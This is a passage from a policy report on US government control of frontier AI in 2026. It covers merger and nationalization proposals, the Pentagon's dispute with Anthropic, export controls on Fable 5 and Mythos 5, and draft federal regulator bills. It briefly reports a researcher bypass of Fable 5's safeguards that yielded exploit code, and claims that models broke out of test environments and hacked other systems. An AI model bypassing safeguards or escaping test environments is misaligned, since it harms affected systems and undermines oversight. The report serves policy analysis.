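A better argument for a merger is probably that it would end racing between companies. Suppose the top two American companies are six and five months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the leader pauses for three months to investigate a worrying test result, it falls two months behind its American rival. A merged project could pause for just as long and still be three months ahead of China.

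But companies could pause together without merging. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause or limit how fast they scale up training. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that regulation could slow the race, and that teams inside a single project might still compete. It also points out that rivalry can improve safety because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

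Another argument, which has little to do with national security, is that the public should share the gains from AI. Sanders makes this case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, on the grounds that developers trained their models on humanity's books, art and code, mostly without permission or payment. He compares his fund to Norway's, which invests the country's oil wealth and is now worth more than $2 trillion.

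The bill he introduced in June 2026 would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI. If the fund held $7 trillion and paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. Most families would welcome that amount, but it would replace only a small part of a lost salary.

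Sharing the gains doesn't require government ownership either, since an ordinary tax could pay for the same checks. But a company that reinvests everything may report no profit for years while its shares soar, and a public stake could capture gains that a tax on profits would miss. Support for a stake also crosses party lines. Vice President JD Vance said President Trump likes the idea, according to Tom’s Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. But Trump's former AI czar David Sacks warned against it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

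### The case against

Even people who want a national project worry about concentrated power. Harris and Harris write that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Forethought gives three reasons why merging the companies would make this more likely. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The public would get less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell it. The project would also work so closely with the White House that the two would hardly be separate centers of power.

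Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because a chief executive whose company built superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it, whereas the special boards that AI labs set up to restrain themselves failed their first test.

This reply has a flaw. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. Likewise, if a president's orders went to AI systems, the officers who might once have refused those orders could no longer block them.

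Careful design could reduce the danger. Harris and Harris suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions and having overseers talk directly to researchers, so that managers can't filter what they hear. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm key officials, since Congress as a whole didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But its researchers ask what would stop a project from ignoring such limits once it became enormously powerful. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they call the question very uncertain.

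State control could also deprive a lab of the competition and the people that made it successful. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets reveal which ideas work, while officials would have to guess. Huddleston and DeHaven cite old headlines about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly and about Yahoo having won the search wars. A government that had bought stakes in these apparent winners would have backed companies that later lost to competitors.

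Staff might also leave or be unable to stay. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and non-citizens normally can't get security clearances. Beijing seems to have a similar worry about its own labs. Chinese officials have much more power over companies than American officials do, yet The Cairo Review finds that they prefer steering AI companies to seizing them. A nationalized lab could lose its best engineers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power.

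Supporters of a project can answer that the state doesn't have to run everything it directs. Boeing developed bombers with the military and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence in the same way once the initial danger has passed. This is a good defense of government contracts but a much weaker one of Ackerman's plan, which would leave no private owner to develop those uses.

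A government that owns AI companies also has a financial reason to regulate them lightly. If it held half of a $14 trillion industry, a safety rule that cut share prices by 10% would cost the public fund $700 billion. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that regulators would hesitate to enforce such a rule, and that agencies would favor the government's own companies when buying AI. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) suspect that companies might give up stock willingly because they would expect favorable policy worth more in return.

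Sanders wants public ownership to provide both money and control. If the government held a stake without votes and left safety to a separate agency, ownership would provide only the money. His commission would be independent, but it would have to block harmful decisions at the companies whose growth funded the payments to everyone.

The effect on China is the hardest to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for safety work. But Forethought warns that China might respond by merging its own AI efforts, trying harder to steal model weights or even blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

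Harris and Harris answer that China is already racing. They cite a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI infrastructure, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices. But their plan could make the race worse, because it calls for sabotaging rival projects from the start. They mention cooperation with China but report that no national security professional they spoke to took it seriously.

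Including other countries might make an AI project less threatening. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favors a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Neither coalition would include China, the main US rival, so either might do more to reassure US allies than to reassure China.

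### The atomic precedent

The United States has put an entire technology under state control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the commission's five civilian members with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress also banned patents on inventions that were useful only for making this material or atomic weapons.

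The act also made a broad range of information about atomic weapons and energy secret from the moment it was created, even by a private scientist. A similar law for AI would let the government control research that it had neither paid for nor carried out, which the usual limit on classification prevents.

Even this monopoly relied on outside organizations. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. In that respect, the commission resembled the project Harris and Harris propose, with the government in charge and contractors doing much of the work.

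Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by allowing private companies to own reactors under license. The commission then had to both promote nuclear power and police its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow, and at hearings in the early 1970s some of its own experts questioned its standards for emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because of these concerns and partly because the 1973 oil crisis had created support for a single agency to develop every kind of energy. The commission's safety role went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its research and weapons work went to the new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

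This history supports the worry about a state that both promotes and polices AI. Harris and Harris would have the department that inherited the commission's development work run an AI project and also monitor security and control. Without a separate safety body, this would restore the arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

The precedent is also discouraging on secrecy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the act, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner hopes for an alliance like the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. But the 1946 act cut Britain off from most American atomic secrets, and Britain later built its own bomb.

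AI differs from atomic energy in ways that make state control harder. The government had built the atomic industry, so in 1946 it had few private owners to compensate. It was also the only lawful customer for a bomb. An AI company sells the same model to banks, schools and armies, so it is difficult to reserve military uses for the state. Harris and Harris note that the operators of a nuclear weapon can choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, whereas a person can ask an AI system to do almost anything. Launch codes and two-person rules would therefore need a lot of adapting to work for AI.

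Uranium is also scarce and heavy, while anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights. Advanced chips are more like uranium. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control. But much of the chipmaking takes place in Taiwan, and Congress can't nationalize factories there. Controlling chips would also achieve less if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer of them.

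In 1946 only the United States had an atomic bomb. Today Chinese developers publish open-weight models not far behind the best closed ones, and an American law that made model weights state property would not affect those models.

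## What happened when Washington began to control model releases in 2026?

By the summer of 2026, American officials had a say in when the most capable AI models reached the public, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. They gained this influence through procurement rules, export controls and informal requests, much as the idea of soft nationalization predicts. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that in practice a company needs the government's approval to release a model.

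### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first confrontation was about a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those limits were in force.

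In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every military AI contract allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usage limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26.

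The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It relied mainly on a power Congress had created in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive military systems.

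The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that officials had punished it for criticizing them, which violates the First Amendment, and had done so without first giving it a chance to respond.

Lin was also unconvinced that the Pentagon had really feared sabotage. It had originally worried that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, a Pentagon official emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

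On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has some basis, because a developer shapes what its models will refuse. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests wouldn't be enough.

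The appeals ruling applies to the Pentagon's own systems and to contractors' work on them (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It doesn't restore the much wider bans that Lin struck down. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20.

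The dispute was not over whether Anthropic could release a model, but it matters for releases because every other developer saw what refusing the government might cost. Anthropic gave evidence that the bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Mythos and the June executive order

On April 7, during the litigation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. The same ability helps defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them, so whoever gets the model first has an advantage. Anthropic briefed senior officials and then gave access only to selected organizations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos while the department was telling judges that Anthropic was a threat.

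Mythos also pushed the White House toward a formal process. An early draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days to test a model, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had helped delay the order, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

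Under the order, which the Federal Register published in full, a developer can ask while a model is still in development whether it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this based on the classified cyber tests. If it is, the government can have up to 30 days of access before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

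Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release as many people assumed, and that the order sets no limit on what comes next. A model could in principle stay with the government and a few favored companies indefinitely. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner.

The order covers only cyber risk and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for a clearinghouse meant to coordinate the repair of software flaws. If a major developer declined to take part, its models would go untested.

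Three clauses determine the order's legal force. Under the first, the release process does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The second prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a review that ran past 30 days. The third, which has received less attention but mattered most, leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export control law, which it did ten days later.

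### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including Americans.

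Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including older versions of Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

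If Anthropic is right, the ban did very little for security, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But it also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That makes the department's decision harder to understand, unless officials knew something they haven't disclosed.

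The controls ended in two stages. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

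The known terms are modest. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to let government partners test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, to tell officials quickly about serious attempts to bypass safeguards, to give the government computing power for research, and to work toward a shared industry standard. Anthropic described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it's difficult to tell how many of them the government demanded.

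### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

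OpenAI's experience was closer to the June order than Anthropic's, but neither company went through the process the order describes. Officials had until August 1 to design it.

| | The process in the order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The NSA director, with other agencies | The Commerce Department | Officials, through a request to OpenAI |
| Trigger | Classified tests of cyber capability | A report by Amazon researchers | OpenAI's preview of its plans and model |
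| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Three days after release | At launch |
| Legal force | None, because developers volunteer | A binding export control order | None |
| Result | No defined end point | Offline for 19 days | Limited to selected partners for about two weeks |

The framework was ready on time, but the White House kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that officials wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials met the big technology companies the next day. A left-right coalition asked for its publication in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that large companies received.

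One feature that did become public is that the framework applies only to closed models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it expressly avoids restricting open models after their release. This spares small American developers and researchers a burden they might struggle to handle. It also means that the strongest Chinese models, which are mostly open, avoid a delay that American companies face. A voluntary process was never likely to reach Chinese developers anyway, and the administration has considered other ways to restrict their models, such as requiring a license to deal with the companies that make them.

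Very little is known about how the reviews have run since August. The framework was still secret in mid-October, even after the White House safety commitments of September. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public record shows how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether any model failed.

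### Is it licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the best-known case that the government is in effect licensing AI models. He argues that its steps together amount to a license, though no single one does. The government sets secret standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. Companies can also see from what happened to Anthropic that resisting is risky.

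The administration's position is that developers take part voluntarily and don't need a license. The text of the order supports this, as does the exemption for open models, since a true licensing system would be unlikely to let a developer avoid review by publishing its weights. But Anthropic received a binding order on June 12, which voluntary cooperation can't explain. Lutnick also said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which suggests that they had the power to withhold approval.

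Conner's account better explains why OpenAI agreed to a request that had no legal force. Complying delayed the broad launch by 12 days, while OpenAI would have lost 19 days to a ban like Anthropic's. If only lost time mattered, OpenAI should have complied only if it put the chance of such a ban above 63%. A much smaller chance would have been enough to make it cooperate, however, because a ban would also cut off customers who had already built products on the model, and it could last longer than 19 days. When OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI couldn't know how much longer that would last.

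Fear is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years before the June agreement, and OpenAI has said it will push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Just Security suggests that leading companies may welcome the arrangement because official approval makes them look responsible and helps keep smaller competitors out. This is the standard worry about regulatory capture, and it's compatible with Conner's, since a company can fear the government and still profit from being on its list.

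A licensing rule would also normally apply to every company. Nobody has shown that the administration reviews every leading closed model, or that it has permanently blocked one. The arrangement is probably best described as a voluntary program, created by the order and backed by the threat of export controls. Whether to call this "licensing" matters less than whether a developer could refuse, and the events of June suggest that refusing would be very risky.

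Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to define a temporary government power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic has also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. One bill now in Congress would put release approval into law.

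### What executive control does well and badly

The main advantage of executive action is speed. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, while Congress has not passed a frontier AI law all year. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model attack power grids, such a quick response could have mattered a great deal, and even a well-run licensing agency might have struggled to act faster after a release.

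But the department acted before the government had a process for testing such claims. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, officials had blocked a model that was safe enough. The only tool available was a rule meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it shut out American hospitals and banks too. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier.

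Some secrecy is easy to defend, because if officials published their cyber tests, developers could train models to do well on them and attackers might learn where to look. De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing what triggers a review. Export rules have worked this way for decades. Companies knew which encryption key lengths required a license, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the public trigger could be a computing threshold like the EU's. That would be an imperfect screen, because training methods become more efficient and later adjustments can make a model more dangerous without much extra computing, but developers would at least know in advance whether to expect a review.

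The government seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders then had one less way to check whether officials' worries were justified.

A company that disagrees with officials has few ways to appeal. The supply chain designation's only built-in appeal was to the Pentagon, which upheld its own decision in June. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The courts were more useful, though unpredictable. The California court suspended the bans within weeks through a preliminary injunction. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation because the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial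 harm" while the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

GPT-5.6 was delayed for less than two weeks, so even a quick court would have been too slow to help. OpenAI would also have had little to challenge, because it had agreed to a request and there was no order for a judge to strike down. De Mooy proposes that every review end in a written decision with reasons, and that the developer be free to release the model if the government runs out of time. Officials now face no consequence for a slow review, but under the second rule they would have to finish the work or find a legal basis for a longer restriction.

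Favoritism is the most serious charge and the hardest to test. About 100 organizations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, so officials who help choose the recipients can reward their friends. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee waits. There's no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders might not find out if it did.

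The strongest evidence that the administration would abuse such a power is Lin's finding that it had already used one national security label to punish a critic. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing, it warned that the appeals ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The evidence of abuse in controlling model releases is weaker. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon feud had anything to do with the export controls, and officials lifted those controls within three weeks. Officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. These actions look more like a response to fears of cyberattacks than an effort only to pursue an enemy.

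The agencies responsible are also understaffed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three that designed the process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA mostly escaped the cuts but lost leaders in a political purge last year. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury, which has a leading role under the order, knows enough about AI to fill the gap. The lack of staff and expertise makes both mistakes and capture more likely.

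The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it judges models that it may also want to use. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. A reviewer who finds a model especially good at breaking into computers might want to keep it from the public for safety, or because it would be a useful weapon while few others had it. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict.

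There is no public evidence that the reviews have found a dangerous flaw or prevented an attack. The closest case is the bypass in Fable 5, but researchers at a private company discovered it, and Anthropic says it exposed only routine defensive work. The reviews may have had successes or failures that remain classified. Officials could help show whether the reviews work, without revealing any vulnerabilities, by publishing how many models they have reviewed, how long each review took and how many reviews led to changes.

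## What would a dedicated federal regulator do?

A dedicated regulator would have many of the powers that officials used in the summer of 2026, but Congress would define those powers, the conditions for using them and the appeals process for companies. Three proposals lead the debate in December 2026. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with Rep. Jay Obernolte in July. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

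### How the idea developed

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI systems above some level of capability and withdraw the license from companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In June 2026, OpenAI moved partly back toward his original position by publishing a blueprint for a federal framework. Its most important requirements are tests for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare across companies, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably stop companies that don't comply from selling to the government.

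The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements depend on test methods and other groundwork that don't exist yet. An auditor can't check whether a model passes a biological weapons test until scientists agree on the test. Every AI bill in Congress has the same problem. A regulator could still begin with duties that need no new science, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft, and add tests as they become reliable.

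### Which companies, and from what moment?

A regulator needs a rule that picks out a few companies without naming them. The July version of FRONTIER does this with three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
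- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses, to keep assessing its safety work.

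*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier.

Because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a startup could spend $10 billion on a model, sell nothing and remain in the lowest tier. The report on a new model is due only at release, so if the startup kept the model for its own staff, it would owe the government no reports until it had a safety incident. Officials could still stop it with an emergency order.

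*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The law wouldn't cover that model unless Congress amended the act.

A company's legal duties can begin when it trains a model, when its own staff first use it or when customers get it. Release is the easiest point to police because it is public, but a model can do damage before then. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy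 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other signatories accuse AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

SAFE would therefore require tests before a company uses a new model internally as well as before it releases one. A rule that began at training would catch problems even earlier, but the regulator could then check only the company's security, its plans and perhaps some partly trained versions, because the finished model wouldn't exist yet.

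### Who tests the models, and what counts as safe?

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, defends private testing on the grounds that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would turn this work into a proper industry and attract money and talent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the July bill because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law, so testing methods can change as models do.

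However, developers would hire their own verifiers, so verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. The July bill would require the regulator to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This should discourage sloppy work, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier could do good business for years before one exposed it. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for fees, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts.

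A tester also needs to know what standard a model must meet. In the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the standard is whether a developer has reduced risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for a very useful model, because large expected benefits could outweigh even a large catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model would bring the public $50 billion a year in benefits and has the 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident used in the earlier example. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it would easily pass the July test. It would pass even if the developer refused to take the $2 billion precaution that halves the risk and would leave society $3 billion better off. A better standard would require every precaution worth its cost. The most useful models are often the most capable, so the July test could be most lenient for the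 most dangerous models.

The July bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. A million $50 scams would fall outside the definition, which leaves them to the courts and existing agencies.

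SAFE would have the government set the safety standards, as ARI's coalition wants. The revised FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would require the least of developers.

### What could the regulator order?

MONITOR would create a full licensing system for the release of advanced models. If the regulator had only emergency powers, developers could release a model unless officials stopped them. The choice matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because delays in licensing keep safe models off the market, while delays in using emergency powers let dangerous ones through. Licensing is especially useful for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

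The July version of FRONTIER would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and officials could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court.

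These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, because officials would have had to state their reasons and the conditions for lifting the ban on Fable 5. They would have done little for OpenAI, which had received only a request. The bill would also make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

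A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A company at the bottom of the top tier spends about $9 million a day on AI, so it would notice a fine of that size. One that spends ten times as much might decide that a profitable release was worth the fine.

### A new agency or an office in Commerce?

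A 2023 options memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy think tank, considered whether the United States should create a new AI agency or use an existing department. Lawmakers have since proposed both. A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry and would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put a testing program in the Energy Department, which already runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience protecting secret information.

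A new agency could concentrate on one job, but it would have to find staff, offices and secure computers before it could test anything. The Commerce Department already has CAISI and the officials who run export controls. But the department exists largely to help American business, so a regulator there would face a milder version of the conflict that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge, and the text doesn't call for Senate confirmation, so a president who wanted to help a favored company would need only the secretary's cooperation.

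Congress could try to make a new agency independent of the president, but the Supreme Court has made this harder. In 2020 it ruled that the president could fire the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The same rule would probably apply to an AI agency with a single powerful head.

### The three proposals side by side

The table compares the bills as they stood in early December 2026. It uses the July version of FRONTIER where reports on the revision give no detail.

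| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Power to block | The commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models |
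| Liability | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties | No new rule reported | No new right to sue in the July version |
| Limits on growth of capabilities | CAISI can require them | None directly | None directly |
| Start dates | Emergency power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Not reported | In the July version, main regulations within 180 days and company frameworks within a year |
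| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would hold a developer liable if the developer's AI agent broke into another company's network without anyone intending it to. This liability rule fits the economic case for using courts and regulators together, at least for harms a developer can afford to pay for.

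The power to limit how fast AI develops is the most unusual part of SAFE. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development. It could also make them keep a set level of human oversight. The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use the power to ban fully automated AI research.

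Such limits would be hard to apply. Capability has no agreed unit of measurement, and a model may improve slowly at law but very quickly at hacking. Computing power is easier to measure, but a company could stay within a computing limit and still make rapid progress through better methods. American limits might not bind Chinese developers. A six-month pause would erase most of the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight model in cyber tasks. Someone who fears losing control of AI may accept that loss, since a lead is of little use to a country that can't control its own systems.

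SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. If it became law in July 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos to Mythos 5 in two months. Until then, the government would be in much the same position as now, with the power to stop a model but no settled way to decide which ones to stop.

### Would the largest developers benefit?

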